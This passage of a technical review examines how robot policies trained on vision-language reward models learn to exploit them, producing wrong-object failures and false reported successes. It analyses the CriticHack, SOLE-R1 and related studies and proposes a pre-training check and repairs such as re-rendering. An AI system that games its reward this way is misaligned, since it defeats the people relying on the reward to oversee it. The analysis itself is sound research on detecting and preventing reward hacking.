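The gap of 14.2 points in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. All the fine-tuning was done in simulation, so the trials show that the faulty behavior carries over to a real robot, but not how strongly it would develop if the policy were trained on real images.

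### How a good accuracy figure hid the problem

Luo and colleagues measured Robometer's accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The AUROC was 0.850 on the initial policy's rollouts, but 0.539, barely better than guessing, when the failures were limited to wrong-object ones.

The overall figure is an average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common each kind is. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures (17%) and 352 were other failures (83%). Robometer separated successes from other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, so

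$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.85.$$

Even if every wrong-object failure had scored above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. A tester can catch this problem by calculating AUROC separately for each kind of failure.

Robometer could detect that the robot was opening a drawer, but it didn't reliably distinguish the drawer named in the instruction from another one. With the instruction changed to "pick up the cup", it scored all the drawer rollouts close to zero. With "open the top drawer", it still gave higher scores to rollouts that had opened the middle drawer (0.75 on average) than to failures that had opened the top one (0.60).

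### Why both outcomes become more common

Robometer did score successes slightly above wrong-object failures on average, 0.64 compared with 0.61. To see why this wasn't enough, suppose that training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout, $r(\tau)$ its reward, $\pi_0$ the initial policy and $\pi$ the new one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the new policy's mix of rollouts differs from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

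$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{\sum_{\tau'} \pi_0(\tau')\, e^{r(\tau')/\beta}}.$$

The formula multiplies each rollout's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If all rollouts with the same outcome have the same reward, the formula applies directly to the outcomes' shares. The example below uses the initial shares from CriticHack, invented rewards and $\beta = 0.5$.

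| Outcome | Share before | Reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Share × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.571 | 28.3% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 0.424 | 21.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.025 | 50.7% |

The average reward before training is 0.32. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. Wrong-object failures are well above it because most rollouts are other failures, whose low scores keep the average low. Successes and wrong-object failures therefore both replace some of those other failures.

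Luo and colleagues saw this exchange in a second drawer experiment, with a different initial policy and drawer layout. They compared the same 512 test attempts before and after each of five Robometer runs. Across the five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes, and another 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

With a weaker penalty, the order of the top two scores determines the result. The next table varies $\beta$ and the reward for wrong-object failures, while keeping the same invented rewards for successes and other failures. Each cell gives the share of successes, followed by the share of wrong-object failures.

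| $\beta$ | Wrong-object reward 0.55 | Wrong-object reward 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.3%, 21.0% | 27.0%, 24.5% |
| 0.1 | 63.7%, 31.7% | 41.2%, 55.7% |
| 0.02 | 93.7%, 6.3% | 9.1%, 90.9% |

In the last column, the success rate rises at first and then collapses. Something similar happened in a more restricted CriticHack experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the policy. In two runs with the GRPO algorithm, successes out of 64 attempts fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. A researcher could tell from these falling success rates that something was wrong, but not from the rising success rate in the main experiment.

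The formula only changes how often existing behaviour occurs, whereas real training also produces new behaviour. Luo and colleagues applied it to the Robometer scores from the main experiment, choosing $\beta$ to match the rise in reward during training. It predicted increases of 9.7 points in successes and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2, so the formula got the direction right but underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures.

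### Predictions on a stacking task

For a stronger test, Luo and colleagues made predictions about a new task before training any policies on it. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target.

When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one position (B) than to stacks made with the cube from the other (A), whether the cube from B was the target or the decoy. The formula therefore predicted that training would push the robot towards choosing the cube at B. This would increase wrong-object failures when the decoy was at B and eliminate them when the target was at B.

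Wrong-object failures rose from 20% to 69% of attempts with the decoy in B and fell from 18% to zero with the target in B. In another set of runs, the target was in A and the decoy was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. Robometer distinguished the blue decoy well enough to favour A across the two colours combined, so wrong-object failures were predicted not to grow, and they again fell from 18% to zero.

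The last prediction required knowing that the policy chose a position in much the same way for both colours. If Luo and colleagues had applied the formula to each colour separately, it would have incorrectly predicted more wrong-object failures with the near-red decoy. The method works best when the researcher understands which behaviours the policy is choosing between.

### A check before training

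These results suggest a check that needs only rollouts of the initial policy:

1. Run the policy on the task. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 rollouts.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. A simulator can do this automatically, and on a real robot a person can do it from the videos.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model. For a dense reward, use the total over the rollout.
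4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average for the rollouts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

The drawer rows below compare wrong-object failures with all rollouts, and the stacking rows compare them with successful stacks. The decoy is the near-red one. "Re-rendered" refers to a repaired reward explained below.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object failures | Comparison group | Expected to grow? | Actual rate |
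|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in B, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, decoy in A, Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, decoy in B, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

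The check was right in all nine studies that Luo and colleagues ran, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. But all nine studies come from one team and two tasks, and choosing the comparison group takes judgement. For example, when the decoy was in A, its average score was 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all rollouts, so the drawer version of the check would have raised a false alarm.

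The check also needs enough wrong-object failures to average. The initial policy had only ten in its 120 trials on the real robot. Robometer gave them an average of 0.59, far above the 0.10 for all the trials, so the warning was clear even with so few. But if the initial policy never touches the upper drawer, the check can't show what would happen if training led the policy there. The team should repeat the labelling during training. To notice a rise from 14% to 25%, the team would need at least 120 labelled rollouts before training and 120 after.

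### Repairing the reward by re-rendering

Stopping training early doesn't solve a problem that the check predicts. In the second drawer experiment, wrong-object failures had already increased by the first checkpoint and kept increasing at each later one. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made the ranking worse, because Robometer responded oddly to the changed instruction.

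Luo and colleagues instead change the images that Robometer scores. After each attempt, their program loads the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the image again without changing anything else. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened the upper one, the new images show the upper drawer in its original position and the middle one still closed, so Robometer has no newly opened drawer to reward.

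On the drawer task, training on this reward raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same changes as training on the simulator's own signal. In the stacking arrangement, training on it eliminated wrong-object failures, which had reached 69%, and raised the success rate from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained on this reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

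Rendering the scene again without moving the objects back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any other object moved more than 1 mm. Most successful attempts at the drawer task also nudge another drawer, and training on this rule reduced successes on that task from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair requires a simulator that can restore and edit past states, so it works only for training in simulation, though the resulting policy can run on a real robot. It also requires a list of the objects named in the instruction, but no outcome labels or retraining of the reward model. The repair hides side effects. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the edited pictures show the glass upright, so a task where such damage matters needs a separate penalty.

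When re-rendering is impossible, labelled failures can help. For the second drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 rollouts labelled by the simulator. Multiplying Robometer's score by the classifier's estimate raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures.

### When a policy trains on a prompted model

CriticHack tests trained reward models, but policies can exploit prompted ones too. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks using only rewards from a VLM. At each scored step, GPT-5 or a Gemini model received the previous image, the current image and its own previous score, and returned a new completion percentage. Robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on seven tasks with GPT-5, five with Gemini, and 24 with SOLE-R1, the team's own trained reward model.

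On most of the tasks that robots failed to learn from the general-purpose models' scores, predicted progress was high while true success stayed close to zero. This comparison uses the highest score in each rollout, so a single mistaken score can make exploitation look worse than it is. But when Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 rollouts by hand, false reports of success were the most common error for GPT-5 (42%), Gemini 3 Pro (38%) and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (35%), compared with 9% for SOLE-R1. A model might report that the robot had lifted an object when the gripper was only hiding it from view. A policy can learn to produce such views without completing the task.

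The prompts kept the frames in order and included the previous score, so they lacked the safeguards used in GVL and in Describe and Assess. The models also date from 2025. The results are strong evidence against using a plain prompt as the only reward for a robot that starts from random movements, but they don't show how well current models or more careful methods would perform.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem when Qwen3-VL-8B answered a yes-or-no question about success on a simulated task called Assemble-Nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but none of the five runs ever completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut.

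Their remedy is to rewrite the instruction before training. A second VLM receives a few successful demonstrations and examples of the first model's mistakes, then proposes a more precise instruction. The program keeps the new version if it improves a score that weights avoiding false successes 100 times as heavily as recognising true ones. On a task with a can, the new instruction reduced the share of unfinished moments judged successful from 26.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of true successes recognised from 100% to 68.8%. These figures come from the same demonstrations used to choose the instruction, so they are probably optimistic. Policies did learn better with the new instructions, including on a real robot that put a lid on a pot.

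Missing some successes is often worthwhile if it means rewarding fewer failures. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that rewarding failures harms learning more than failing to reward successes. One simple way to reward fewer failures is to require more confidence before accepting an attempt. In *VLAW* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen model accepts an attempt only if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, which substantially reduced the number of failures accepted as successes.

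Neither remedy directly addresses wrong-object failures. The demonstrations that Gumbsch and colleagues used show the robot handling the right object, so they can show when a model scores an attempt as successful too early, but not whether it would give the wrong drawer a high score. A higher threshold doesn't help if the model scores both drawers equally. In CriticHack, RoboReward gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95. Adding wrong-object rollouts to the demonstrations would be a sensible extension of the rewriting method, but Gumbsch and colleagues didn't test it.

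The closest result for a prompted model comes from Memmel and colleagues, who used TOPReward to train a robot that kept picking up a toy ice cream cone instead of a banana. The formula helps explain why the success rate stayed low. If both objects earn the same reward, training multiplies their shares by the same factor, so a policy that starts out picking the cone more often will continue to do so.

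That experiment didn't measure whether wrong-object failures grew, and it had no control run with a true reward. Nobody has repeated the CriticHack comparison with GVL, TOPReward or Describe and Assess. The formula doesn't depend on how a model produces its scores, so the check should work for any prompted VLM whose scoring stays fixed during training. Scoring 120 to 512 rollouts using Describe and Assess with Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost about $4 to $18. A team using RL-VLM-F would have to repeat the check during training, because the fitted reward function keeps changing.

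Describe and Assess, which hides the instruction while the model describes the video, gave no reward for picking up the cone. But a cone and a banana are much easier to tell apart than two drawers in the same cabinet. If the model mixed up "upper" and "middle" in its description, that mistake would be enough to reward the wrong drawer.
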